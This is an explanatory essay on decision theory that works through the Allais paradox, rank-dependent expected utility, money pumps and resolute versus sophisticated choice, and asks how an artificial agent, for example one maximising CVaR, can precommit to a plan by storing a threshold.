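# Can artificial agents avoid sure losses by committing to plans instead of changing their attitudes to risk?

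## Why does a series of choices make trouble for some attitudes to risk?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. The standard theory, expected utility theory, allows many attitudes to risk, but it excludes some that plenty of people have and that several philosophers and economists defend as reasonable. Agents with the excluded attitudes do well enough when they choose only once. When they make several choices in a row, however, they may form a plan, see events turn out in a way they had allowed for, and then want to abandon it. In bad cases they suffer a sure loss, meaning that they do worse in every possible case than they would have done under another plan open to them. The designer of an artificial agent could deal with this by changing the agent's attitude to risk, or the agent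 could keep the attitude, fix a plan in advance and follow it.

### Lotteries and the independence axiom

A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the agent has a 50% chance of winning $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. Expected utility theory gives each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and values a lottery L at the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

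EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

An agent conforms to the theory if it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit the theory, for some choice of utilities, if they satisfy four axioms. The first three are that the agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), that its ranking never runs in a circle (transitivity), and, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else however small its probability (continuity). The fourth, independence, is that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same probability, should not change the preference between them. For any lotteries A, B and C, and any probability p above zero, the agent should prefer A to B exactly when it prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability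 p, otherwise C".

An agent that ranks lotteries consistently but breaks independence is a non-expected-utility agent. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described two choices whose prizes depend on a draw from 100 tickets.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Choice 1, gamble | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
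| Choice 2, safer | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Choice 2, gamble | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the safe million in Choice 1 and the gamble in Choice 2. Yet tickets 1–89 pay the same whichever way one chooses, and on the other eleven tickets Choice 1 and Choice 2 are the same choice. No set of utilities can fit both answers. Preferring the safe million in Choice 1 means that

u($1M) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.89·u($1M) + 0.01·u($0).

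Subtract 0.89·u($1M) from both sides, add 0.89·u($0), and the inequality now says that the safer option wins Choice 2 as well.

One reply is that the table leaves out regret, which is part of the outcome for someone who wins nothing after turning down a sure million. That may well be true of people. But, as *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) points out, one can also imagine an agent that cares only about money and still makes the Allais choices, and it is not obvious that such an agent is pursuing money badly.

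### Caution that depends on rank

The economist John Quiggin proposed a formula in 1982 that allows for such choices, as a description of how people behave. The philosopher Lara Buchak later defended the same formula as a theory of rational choice, under the name "risk-weighted expected utility"; Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that the two are formally identical. List the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting at least xᵢ. The rank-dependent value of the lottery is then

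V(L) = u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each further improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. The function r is continuous and always increasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. Because r is always increasing, improving any possible outcome raises the lottery's value. As Easwaran explains, Buchak holds that sensible means-ends reasoning requires only that every possible improvement count for something, though not necessarily in proportion to its probability.

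For example, an agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money values a coin flip for $100 or nothing at 0.25 × $100 = $25, half of what it would win on average. If one draw from a lottery has chance p of paying at least some amount, two independent draws have chance p² of both paying at least that amount. The lottery's rank-dependent value is therefore the expected payoff from drawing twice independently and keeping the worse result.

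The agent with r(p) = p² values every dollar equally, and it is cautious only because it gives less weight to improvements it is less likely to get. An agent can also be cautious because its utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, but that agent still satisfies independence.

With Allais's own prizes, this agent gambles in both choices. It values the gamble in Choice 1 at 0.99² × $1 million + 0.10² × $4 million, or $1,020,100, which is more than the safe $1 million because the $5 million prize is large enough to outweigh its caution. If the top prize is $2 million instead, the agent shows the Allais pattern. It takes the safe $1 million in Choice 1, where the gamble is now worth $990,100, but it gambles in Choice 2, where the gamble is worth $20,000 and the safer option $12,100. Any top prize between $1.21 million and $2.99 million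 produces the same pattern.

### The same choices, one step at a time

So far the agent has made only a single choice. A decision tree shows a series of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. A plan specifies in advance what to choose at every choice point in the tree. Once the agent has a plan, only chance remains, so each plan amounts to a lottery. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along the branches leading to it.

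In 1968 Howard Raiffa turned the Allais choices into a decision tree, which Lotito describes in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. An agent draws a ball at 9:00 from an urn holding 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, the agent gets a fixed prize; if it is white, the agent chooses at 9:05 between $1 million for sure and a lottery with a 10/11 chance of the top prize and a 1/11 chance of nothing. If the orange prize is $1 million, the agent's two plans are the two options in Choice 1; if the orange prize is nothing, they are the options in Choice 2. Raiffa asked whether the choice after a white ball should depend on the orange prize, and whether an agent that had to announce its choice at 8:55 should announce a different one from the one it would make at 9:05. Anyone who answers no to both questions has accepted independence and cannot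 make the Allais choices.

The agent with r(p) = p² cannot answer no to both questions. Suppose the top prize is $2 million and the orange prize is $1 million. At 8:55, the plan to take the sure million is worth $1,000,000 to the agent and the plan to gamble is worth $990,100, so it plans to take the sure million. It then draws a white ball. Taken by itself, the gamble is now worth (10/11)² × $2 million, or about $1,653,000, so the agent would rather gamble.

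Its formula is the same as it was ten minutes earlier, but the gains and losses have different places in the ranking. At 8:55, gambling means a 1% chance of losing the million, at the bottom of the ranking, and a 10% chance of a second million, at the top. The loss has a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 and the gain a weight of 0.10² = 0.01, so the loss counts for about twice as much although it is a tenth as likely. Once the orange balls are ruled out, the loss has a weight of 0.17 and the gain 0.83. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, objects that under rivals to expected utility, agents revise their plans "even though nothing unforeseen has happened".

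Economists had already described such reversals in cases without risk. Robert Strotz wrote in 1956 about consumers whose tastes change over time, and Peter Hammond gave a starker example in 1976, which Lotito also describes. A person is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and then stop, their second choice is never to start, and their last is to become addicted. But once they have started, addiction will make them prefer continuing to stopping.

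A naive chooser re-decides at each step without foresight. It starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and works backwards from them. It sees that it would not stop, strikes that plan off the list, and never starts. Edward McClennen added resolute choice in 1990: the agent chooses the best whole plan and keeps to it, so it takes the drug for a while and then stops. (Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, splits the naive style in two, separating agents that treat each choice as if it were their only one from agents that compare whole plans but do not ask whether they will stick to them. With a single choice point, as in Raiffa's urn, the difference does not matter.)

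At the urn, the naive chooser plans to take the million but gambles at 9:05. The sophisticated chooser knows at 8:55 that it will gamble, so it values its position at $990,100 and would pay up to $9,900 to have its later choice fixed. A money pump exploits this kind of willingness to pay. It is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for what it could have kept for free, even though the agent knows the offers in advance. The resolute chooser takes the million at 9:05 without paying anything.

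### What Hammond proved, and what it leaves open

When the white ball is out, the naive and the sophisticated chooser both look only at the options in front of them. They follow separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Gustafsson calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability, and Hammond writes of "consistency" in subtrees. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, calls it "consequentialism", a word that Hammond uses for a different axiom.

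Suppose that an agent accepts separability and always follows the plan it ranked highest at the start. It faces a decision tree that lets it choose between lotteries A and B with probability p, and otherwise gives it C. By separability, if it reaches the choice, it picks as it would if C had never been a possible outcome. Because it follows its plans, the plan it ranked highest at the start must have prescribed the same pick. But the plan to pick A is the lottery "A with probability p, otherwise C", and the plan to pick B is the same mixture with B in place of A. The agent must therefore rank the two mixtures in the same order as A and B, whatever C is, which is what independence requires.

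This is the core of the result that Hammond (1988) made famous in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*. His axioms divide up the assumptions slightly differently. They require a rule for behaviour that covers every finite decision tree, is consistent in subtrees, and depends only on which lotteries a tree makes available, not on its shape. From these he derives a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence, and also assuming continuity yields expected utility. Etchart-Vincent points out a less obvious premise, that an agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the single lottery with the same overall probabilities. A non-expected-utility agent could escape the argument by rejecting this premise, but then it would no longer have an easy way to work out what a plan is worth.

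The proof shows that separability, following one's plans, and a preference that breaks independence cannot all hold, but it doesn't establish which should be given up. Hammond thinks separability is close to a tautology, since an agent at a choice point faces only what lies ahead of it. The economist Mark Machina disagrees. In his view, which Lotito sets out in detail, a risk that came to nothing is still part of the agent's experience and may still count in its later choices. The agent at 9:05 therefore keeps all 100 balls in the calculation. It compares $1,000,000 with $990,100, as it did at 8:55, and takes the sure million.

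*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* gives a reason to think that the two requirements, separability and sticking to a plan, rest on different aims. If an agent aims at each moment to get the best lottery still available, it has reason to respect separability, but it does nothing wrong by dropping an earlier plan. If it aims for the whole series to go well as judged from the start, it has reason to stick to the plan but none to respect separability. An agent with only one of these aims has no reason to accept both requirements, so they give it no reason to accept independence. This seems right as far as Hammond's theorem goes, since an agent can keep its plans, drop separability and hold on to a preference that violates independence. Critics of resolute choice, including Gustafsson, have further objections.

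### Two remedies

Preference rewriting is a lasting change to the agent's ranking of lotteries, here into one that satisfies independence. The agent at the urn could do this by replacing r(p) = p² with r(p) = p. Its plans and later choices would then agree in every tree. But it would also lose its caution everywhere, even in single choices where caution caused no difficulty. It would value the coin flip for $100 at $50 instead of $25, and it would gamble in Choice 1.

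Precommitment is a step taken now that ensures a later choice follows the present plan. The agent keeps its ranking and arranges at 8:55 that it will take the million if the ball is white. People usually need outside help to do this. Etchart-Vincent describes a drinker who throws the bottles away, or who tells everybody about the decision and relies on social pressure, and connects such devices with weakness of will. People can often get around these devices, since the drinker can buy another bottle, and setting them up may take money or effort.

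In principle, a program's later choices can be fixed in advance by editing the process that produces them, which a person cannot do. The program's choice at 9:05 depends on code and stored data, and someone with access to these at 8:55, perhaps the program itself, can write the planned choice into them. The program then makes that choice without reconsidering it, so it has no temptation to resist. But the same access would let the program or its designer replace p² with p, so its attitude to risk becomes easier to change too.

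## How does the sure loss arise, and how does a plan prevent it?

The agent at the urn would pay up to $9,900 to have its later choice fixed. Gustafsson describes a small decision tree, the Independence Money Pump, in which this kind of willingness to pay leads to a sure loss. The pump works on any agent that prefers A to B but also prefers "B with probability p, otherwise C" to "A with probability p, otherwise C".

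### The Independence Money Pump

The agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money has preferences of this kind. Let A be $100 for sure, B be a 50% chance of $300 and otherwise nothing, and C be $300 for sure. A fair coin decides between the two branches, so p is 1/2. On their own, A is worth $100 to the agent and B is worth 0.5² × $300 = $75.

The agent starts out holding a ticket that pays $300 if the coin lands tails and gives it the gamble B if the coin lands heads. The exploiter has two offers, and the agent knows about both from the beginning. Before the toss, the exploiter offers to go away in return for a fee. If the agent pays, it keeps its ticket and hears nothing more. If it refuses and the coin lands heads, the exploiter offers to swap B for A at no charge. With a fee of $10, the agent's three plans have these results:

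| Plan | Tails (1/2) | Heads, B would win (1/4) | Heads, B would lose (1/4) | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the fee, keep B | $300 | $300 | $0 | $168.75 |
| Refuse the fee, swap B for A | $300 | $100 | $100 | $150 |
| Pay the fee | $290 | $290 | −$10 | $158.75 |

Keeping B gives a 75% chance of $300, which is worth 0.75² × $300 = $168.75. Swapping gives at least $100 and a 50% chance of $200 more, which is worth $100 + 0.5² × $200 = $150. The fee comes off every outcome, so it lowers the value of the first plan by $10.

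B is ahead by $18.75 before the toss but behind by $25 after heads. The order flips for the same reason as at the urn, but here the agent plans to gamble and then wants to play safe, the reverse of what happened there.

The coin need not be fair. If heads has probability q, the plan to keep B leads by 100q − 125q² dollars before the toss. The lead is positive for every q between 0 and 0.8, and is at most $20.

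### Three agents in the same tree

The sophisticated chooser works backwards. If it refuses the fee and the coin lands heads, it will prefer $100 to a gamble worth $75, so it will swap. Refusing is therefore worth $150 and paying is worth $158.75, so it pays. It would pay any fee below $18.75. But in every column of the table, paying leaves the agent $10 worse off than refusing the fee and keeping B. That plan was in the tree from the start.

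The naive chooser refuses the fee because it intends to keep B, but it swaps anyway when the coin lands heads. It ends up following a plan that it ranked $18.75 below its original one. This is not a sure loss, because the chooser gets $100 in the cases where B would have paid nothing.

A naive chooser can be exploited in a different decision tree. Suppose that it starts with the other ticket, which pays $100 on heads and $300 on tails. The exploiter offers to replace the $100 with B for $10 and, if the coin lands heads, to change B back to $100 for another $10. The naive chooser pays the first $10, meaning to keep B, but pays the second if the coin lands heads. It ends up with $80 on heads and $290 on tails, instead of $100 and $300. A sophisticated chooser foresees that it would change back, so it refuses the first offer. In the Independence Money Pump, by contrast, the payment comes first,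 and the agent pays because it foresees what it would choose later.

The resolute chooser refuses the fee, keeps B when the coin lands heads, and pays nothing. But it ends up with nothing one time in four, and after heads it turns down a swap it would have paid up to $25 for if it had considered only the options then available.

The sure loss requires neither an exploiter nor known probabilities. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent follows a formula that is related to the rank-dependent one but weights events directly. It gives less weight to either a win on black or a win on yellow than to a win on red, which it knows has a probability of 1/3.

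The agent can take a small bonus plus a bet that pays 100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow. This bet has a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the proportions of black and yellow. Alternatively, the agent can wait for the coin to land and then choose between a bet on red with no bonus and a bet with twice the original bonus. The second of these is on black after heads and on yellow after tails. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would choose red after either result and lose the bonus, so it takes the first bet. If it had waited and then bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, it would have won in the same cases, with twice the bonus.

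### What the pump assumes

Several of Gustafsson's assumptions hold automatically in the running example. One is that an agent that prefers one option to another will still prefer that option after some small amount is deducted from it, so the agent can be charged a fee. Here the margin is $18.75. Another is that such a tree is possible, with the same toss governing the ticket whether or not the agent pays. Otherwise one could not compare the plans case by case.

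The agent must also reason backwards. This requirement is generally more contentious, because the agent may have to trust itself to choose rationally at points it could reach only by mistake. Gustafsson builds the tree to avoid this difficulty. An agent that reasons backwards will pay, and paying ends the series, so it never has to predict what it would do after an irrational choice.

The agent must also know the whole decision tree in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you is not necessarily a sign of irrationality.

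The sure-loss argument depends mainly on separability, which leads the agent to compare $100 with $75 and ignore the tails branch once the coin has landed heads. The resolute chooser rejects separability, so the prediction that it will swap fails.

The argument needs two further principles to show that the agent's preferences are irrational and don't merely lead to a loss. The first is that a rational agent that knows the decision tree does not pay for what it would have had by refusing every offer. The second is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation. A machine's designer may care less about the second principle than a philosopher asking which preferences are rational. If the machine will hardly ever face such a tree, the possibility of the money pump is a weak reason to change its attitude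 to risk.

Another possible fix is a rule never to pay for something one could have for free. In the running example, an agent with this rule refuses the fee but still swaps after heads. It avoids the sure loss, but by its own ranking before the toss it would have done better to pay the $10, which would have given it a plan worth $158.75 instead of $150.

Jaffray examines a more general rule of this sort, which he calls justifiable choice. A plan is dominated if some other plan does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. At each step the agent rules out any move that belongs only to dominated plans, and otherwise chooses as a sophisticated agent would. It never pays a fee merely to return to an earlier position, and it never pays to avoid information. Jaffray nevertheless constructs a tree in which the agent ends up with a dominated plan. Each of its moves belongs to some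 undominated plan, but the moves come from different plans and together form a dominated one, so the agent has to choose a plan as a whole to be safe.

### Why the best whole plan is never a sure loss

The general result requires only that, when the agent assigns values to plans at the start, a plan that does worse than another in every case gets a lower value than the other. A finite tree contains finitely many plans, so at least one of them, P, has the highest value. If P were a sure loss, the tree would contain a plan Q that does better in every case. Q would then have a higher value than P, which is impossible, so P is not a sure loss.

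The proof does not use independence. It applies to rank-dependent value, which rises whenever any possible outcome improves. If Q does better than P in every case, we can turn P into Q by improving P's outcomes one case at a time, and each step raises the value.

Some measures of risk fail this test. For example, suppose an agent values a lottery at its average payoff minus 0.05 times its variance. A coin flip for $2 or $102 has an average of $52 and a variance of 2,500, so the agent values it at −$73. It would rather have $1 for sure, although the flip always pays more. Committing to its favourite plan would not protect this agent, because that plan may itself be a sure loss.

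The proof excludes agents with circular preferences for another reason. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no best plan to commit to, because for each option there is another it prefers.

The proof also requires the agent to know the tree. It compares P only with the plans the agent has listed, over the cases it has listed, so it guarantees nothing about an offer the agent did not list.

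Finally, the agent has to follow the plan. The sophisticated chooser in the running example also ranks "refuse the fee, keep B" highest, but it pays $10 because it correctly predicts that it would not keep B.

Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent has passed up anything. Rachael Briggs argues that it has, using a case in which an agent with r(p) = p² turns down free information that comes with a bonus. The running example allows a similar case. If the agent is offered $10 to accept the later chance to swap, it refuses, because taking the $10 and then swapping would leave it with a plan worth $160 instead of $168.75. Yet it could have taken the money and never swapped, which on Briggs's view required only two choices, each of which it was able to make.

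Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that the better plan was not available to a sophisticated chooser. Such a chooser treats its later choices much as it treats other people's. It can influence them but cannot make them now, so the whole plan is never an option. Buchak compares this to a game in which two players each do the best they can given what the other will do, and end up with a result that both like less than another one. Gustafsson accepts that paying the fee is reasonable given the agent's preferences, but blames the preferences, because they are why the agent cannot rely on itself.

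Both sides agree that choosing a dominated plan is irrational when a better one is available, and Briggs does not dispute that resolute choosers avoid dominated plans. For an artificial agent, the remaining question is largely whether it can commit to the better plan, which depends on how the program works. If it can store the instruction "keep B" before the toss, in a form that its later self will execute, then the whole plan is an option at that time, and Buchak's defence of the sophisticated chooser would no longer excuse paying the exploiter.

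### The price of commitment

Precommitment adds a branch to the decision tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. He knows their song will change his mind, so he has himself tied to the mast. His problem comes from a change of taste and is unrelated to independence, but the remedy still causes him shame and discomfort.

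Suppose that the agent can commit itself to keeping B at a commitment cost of k dollars, which it pays before the toss and therefore in every case. The exploiter still asks for a fee of f dollars. A sophisticated agent now compares three values:

- commit and keep B: 168.75 − k
- pay the exploiter: 168.75 − f
- do neither, and swap after heads: 150, which is 168.75 − 18.75

It takes the largest. Compared with following the best plan for free, it loses

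min(k, f, 18.75).

| Commitment cost k | Fee f | What the agent does | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10 | Commits and keeps B | $1 |
| $12 | $10 | Pays the exploiter | $10 |
| $25 | $20 | Does neither, swaps after heads | $18.75 |

The losses in the table differ in kind. The $1 and the $10 are lost however the coin lands. The $18.75 is a drop in the agent's valuation, and in a quarter of cases the agent ends up better off for having swapped. In general, this drop is the difference between the value of the best plan and the value of the plan the agent would carry out if it neither committed nor paid, both assessed at the start. It is $9,900 in the urn example. It is zero for an agent that satisfies independence, so such an agent has no reason to pay for either remedy.

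The exploiter in this tree is in effect selling a commitment device. The agent can pay the exploiter f dollars to remove a later option that it expects to misuse, or it can get the same result by committing on its own for k dollars. An exploiter who knows k must therefore ask for less than k, or the agent will commit instead. If committing costs $1, the agent will never pay more than $1 to avoid the swap. It may not even have to use its own device, because being able to use it already limits the fee.

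Gustafsson uses the cost of commitment to argue in the opposite direction. If binding oneself is an extra option, one can make it so costly that the agent will not choose it and faces the original pump again. This is correct, and the formula shows how high the cost must be. If k is above f, the agent pays the exploiter as before. If k is below f, the agent spends k on protection and the exploiter gets nothing. Gustafsson's argument therefore shows that commitment cannot protect every agent in every possible tree, but not that an agent with a cheap way to commit has much to lose.

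An agent that pays $1 to commit to keeping B still ends up with $1 less in every case than one that keeps B without a commitment device. That dollar is a sure loss, though a limited one, if the first agent could also have kept B without the device. On Buchak's account it could not have, because it would otherwise have swapped, so the dollar is an ordinary expense. Only a free commitment avoids the loss on either view.

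The agent may also be able to spread the cost over many decisions. An exploiter who can repeat the offer collects f every time, as long as the agent treats each round as a separate problem. If a single payment of k covers every round, it is worth making if the fees would otherwise total more than k. With a fee of $10, a device that costs $95 pays for itself by the tenth round.

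## How can a program make its later self follow the plan?

In the running example, a commitment device only has to make the program keep B if the coin lands heads. A designer can build one in at least four ways, which differ in what the program stores before the toss.

| Mechanism | What the program stores | What it does after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed table of actions | An action for every possible history | Looks up "keep B" |
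| Removal of later options | Nothing that it must consult later | Keeps B, because it can no longer swap |
| Summary of the past carried forward | One or a few numbers, updated at each step | Compares A with B using those numbers |
| Evaluation from the starting point | The original decision tree and ranking | Compares whole plans, $168.75 with $150 |

### What each mechanism requires

With a fixed table, the program finds the best plan before the toss, writes down an action for each choice point, and afterwards only looks up entries. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) similarly describes pre-commitment as choosing decision rules at the start and applying them at every later time. The running example needs only one entry, but in general the table needs one for every history, meaning every sequence of events and choices that can lead to a choice point.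 A game of twenty rounds, each of which can go two ways, has more than a million histories. The table also has no entry for a history that the designer did not foresee.

The program might remove an option by deleting the routine that accepts swaps or giving up its permission to trade, much as Ulysses gave up the use of his hands. This works even if the later program reevaluates everything, because it can no longer act on its preference for A. The other three mechanisms work only if the later program uses what its earlier self stored and doesn't recalculate. But the same option may belong to the plan after some histories and not after others. The program then has to remove the option only under certain conditions, and a full list of those conditions is another table of actions.

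A program can implement Machina's proposal for the agent at the urn by evaluating plans from the starting point. At each choice, it selects the option that completes the best plan as judged at the start. It must store the whole tree and take into account what it would have done in the branches that did not occur, because the value of a whole plan depends on them.

The program can avoid most of this storage by keeping only a summary of the past events that matter to the plan. It still evaluates its options at each step, using this summary. How short the summary can be depends on the agent's attitude to risk. For one widely used measure of risk, a single number is enough.

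### The average of the worst outcomes

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a lottery, at level α, is the average of the worst fraction α of its outcomes. CVaR equals the ordinary average when α is 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α approaches zero. Banking regulators use it, and it has become a standard objective for cautious agents in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps.

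CVaR is a limiting case of rank-dependent value, with utility equal to money. Its weighting function r(p) is zero until p reaches 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1. For α = 1/2, r(p) = 2p − 1 when p is above one half, so an agent that ranks options this way ignores improvements that it has at most an even chance of getting.

Suppose such an agent, with α = 1/2, faces the running example. If it plans to keep B, it has a 1/4 chance of nothing and a 3/4 chance of $300. The worst half of these outcomes is split equally between nothing and $300, so the plan scores $150. The plan to swap B for A scores only $100, because every outcome in its worst half is $100. But if the agent recalculates after the coin lands heads, it prefers to swap, because B now pays nothing in its worst half and scores $0, while A scores $100.

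The exploiter can money-pump this agent too. A sophisticated chooser foresees the swap, so it values refusing the fee at $100 and paying a $10 fee at $140. It would pay any fee below $50.

CVaR is convenient because one can calculate it without first working out which outcomes belong to the worst share. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed this for losses with continuous distributions, and Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covered distributions made up of separate scenarios, like the ones here. For gains, the formula is

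CVaR_α(X) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[(η − X)⁺] }.

The number η is a threshold. The shortfall, (η − X)⁺, is the amount by which the payoff X falls below η, or zero if it doesn't. E is the average over all cases.

Raising η by one dollar increases the first term by a dollar, and it increases the shortfall by a dollar in every case where the payoff is below η. The formula's value therefore changes by 1 − P(X < η)/α, which is positive until the chance of a payoff below η reaches α. At that point, the cases below η are the worst share α, and the formula subtracts their average shortfall from η, which leaves their average payoff.

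### The threshold as a commitment

An agent that wants the plan with the highest CVaR has to choose a plan and a threshold together. It can do this in either order. In particular, it can find the plan with the smallest expected shortfall for each threshold, and then pick the threshold with the highest score. In the running example, with 1/α = 2, some of the results are:

| Threshold η | Expected shortfall, keep B | Expected shortfall, swap | Best score |
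|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $25 | $0 | $100 |
| $200 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| $300 | $75 | $100 | $150 |
| $400 | $175 | $200 | $50 |

The best threshold is $300, and the corresponding plan is to keep B. The agent stores the number 300 and waits for the coin.

When the coin lands heads, the agent chooses the option with the smaller expected shortfall below $300 instead of recalculating CVaR. A pays $100 for sure, so it falls short by $200. B falls short by $300 half the time and otherwise not at all, so its expected shortfall is $150 and the agent keeps it.

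This agrees with the original plan because an expected shortfall is an ordinary average. Before the toss, each plan's expected shortfall was half the heads part plus half the tails part. The tails part was the same for both plans, so dropping it cannot change their order. With a fixed threshold, then, separability doesn't make the agent depart from its original plan, and the agent can plan step by step.

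An agent that searched for the best threshold again after heads would find $100. At that threshold A has no shortfall and scores $100, while B scores nothing at any threshold from $0 to $300. The agent would replace its $300 threshold with $100 and then swap. It is committed to the plan only in the sense that it doesn't repeat the search. A designer who wants the plan to hold has to keep the threshold at $300 and make sure that the later program minimises the shortfall below it.

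A single threshold also coordinates choices in different branches, which evaluation from the starting point may fail to do. Suppose that, whichever way a fair coin lands, the agent can take $100 for sure or a 75% chance of $200. Taking the sure money after both results scores $100. So does gambling after both, because the worst half of the outcomes is then split equally between $0 and $200. But taking the sure money after heads and gambling after tails scores only $75.

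A program that recalculates the best whole plan after the toss might choose the first of the tied plans if it sees heads and the second if it sees tails. It would then follow the plan worth $75, even though its reasoning was sound after either result. A stored threshold prevents this. With a threshold of $100, the agent takes the sure money in both branches, and with $200 it gambles in both. Without a threshold, the program needs a fixed rule for breaking ties.

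### When money arrives along the way

In the running example all the money comes at the end, so the threshold never changes. Jeong and Hong (2026), in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, prove more generally that a fixed threshold is enough when an agent only decides when to stop and collects a single payoff. The agent's choice doesn't need to depend on anything else in the past.

If payments arrive at several points, the agent has to keep track of them. Bäuerle and Ott worked out how in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011). ("Average value at risk" is another name for CVaR.) They use a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step planning. At each step the agent takes an action, which together with its current state determines the probabilities of the next state and of the payment. If the agent maximises an expected total, it can work backwards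 from the last step and needs to know only its current state. For CVaR the current state is not enough, so Bäuerle and Ott add a running threshold to it.

Their formulas are for costs. For gains without discounting, the update is the one that Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use: subtract each payment from the threshold as it arrives. Let x be the state, t the threshold that remains, r the next payment and x′ the next state. The smallest expected shortfall that the agent can achieve is then

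W(x, t) = min over actions of E[ W(x′, t − r) ],

and at the end, when no payments remain, W(x, t) is t if t is positive and zero otherwise. The agent solves this backwards for every threshold and then chooses its starting threshold by the formula for CVaR. If it discounts later payments by a factor γ per step, it also divides the remaining threshold by γ at each step, which restates it in the values of the new period.

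A small change to the running example shows how the threshold guides the agent's choice. Suppose that after heads, before the exploiter makes the offer, a second fair coin decides whether the agent receives a bonus of $150. The best starting threshold is still $300. Without the bonus, the agent still has $300 remaining when it chooses, so it keeps B as before. With the bonus, only $150 remains. A falls short of that by $50 and B by $75 on average, so the agent swaps B for A.

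This plan scores $200, and the next best, keeping B in both cases, scores $187.50. The exploiter's offer and the lotteries A and B are the same in both cases, so a program that knew only its current options could not follow the plan. A program that calculated CVaR afresh in each case would swap both times.

Bäuerle and Ott prove that if there is a best plan among all plans, including those that use the full history, then some best plan depends only on the current state and the remaining threshold. They call the threshold a "sufficient statistic". A game of twenty rounds that each pay $0 or $1 has about a million possible histories, but they lead to only 21 possible values of the remaining threshold.

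Bäuerle and Ott tried the method on a casino game. A gambler starts with 5 units and plays five rounds, with a 0.8 probability of winning each, and may bet any whole number of the units they have. A gambler who cares about the worst 88% of outcomes bets everything every time, which yields 160 units about a third of the time and nothing otherwise. One who cares about the worst 2.5% never bets. For a gambler who cares about the worst 51%, the method finds a plan in between. In 100,000 simulated games, this plan averaged 12.3 units over its worst 51%, compared with 0 for betting everything and 5 for never betting.

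### Carrying a risk level instead

The running threshold can take any value in a wide range, which makes the planning problem larger, so researchers have looked for a more convenient number to track. The most popular candidate is the risk level itself. After each event, the agent replaces α with a new level between 0 and 1 and judges what remains by its CVaR at that level.

The new level is α times a factor that measures how over-represented the branch is in the worst share. If the agent in the running example plans to swap, its worst half lies entirely in the heads branch. Heads has probability 1/2, so it is over-represented by a factor of 2, and the level after heads is 2 × 1/2 = 1. If the agent plans to keep B, half of its worst half consists of $300 payoffs, which could come from either branch, so the level after heads could be anything from 1/2 to 1. At level 1 the agent compares plain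 averages and prefers B ($150) to A ($100). It prefers A at level 1/2 and is indifferent at level 3/4.

The right risk level therefore depends on the plan, but the agent is trying to use the level to find the plan. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm for doing this, and many later methods built on it. Jia Lin Hau and colleagues found in 2023 that it doesn't always return the best plan, and Godbout and Durand (2025) explain why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. The algorithm scores a plan by adjusting risk levels one step at a time, but sometimes no consistent assignment of levels reproduces the plan's actual worst outcomes. The score is never below the plan's true CVaR but can be above it, so the algorithm may choose a plan because its score is too high.

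Godbout and Durand also prove that even a better algorithm could not always find a single policy that works for agents with every starting risk level, which was the method's main appeal. A policy here is a rule that gives an action for each state and risk level. In their small example, the agent has an even chance of reaching a state where it must choose among three actions. The best plan takes a different action there for each of the starting levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the level on arrival is 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that depends only on the state and the level gives the same action in all three, so it is wrong for at least two of them.

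Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each risk profile. But their theorem is about storing the risk level, and storing the threshold instead avoids the defect. In the running example, every agent that maximises CVaR can follow the same rule, which is to keep B after heads if the remaining threshold is above $200 and swap if it is below. Agents with different values of α differ only in their starting threshold. Those with α below 3/8 start at $100 and swap, while those with α above 3/8 start at $300 and keep B.
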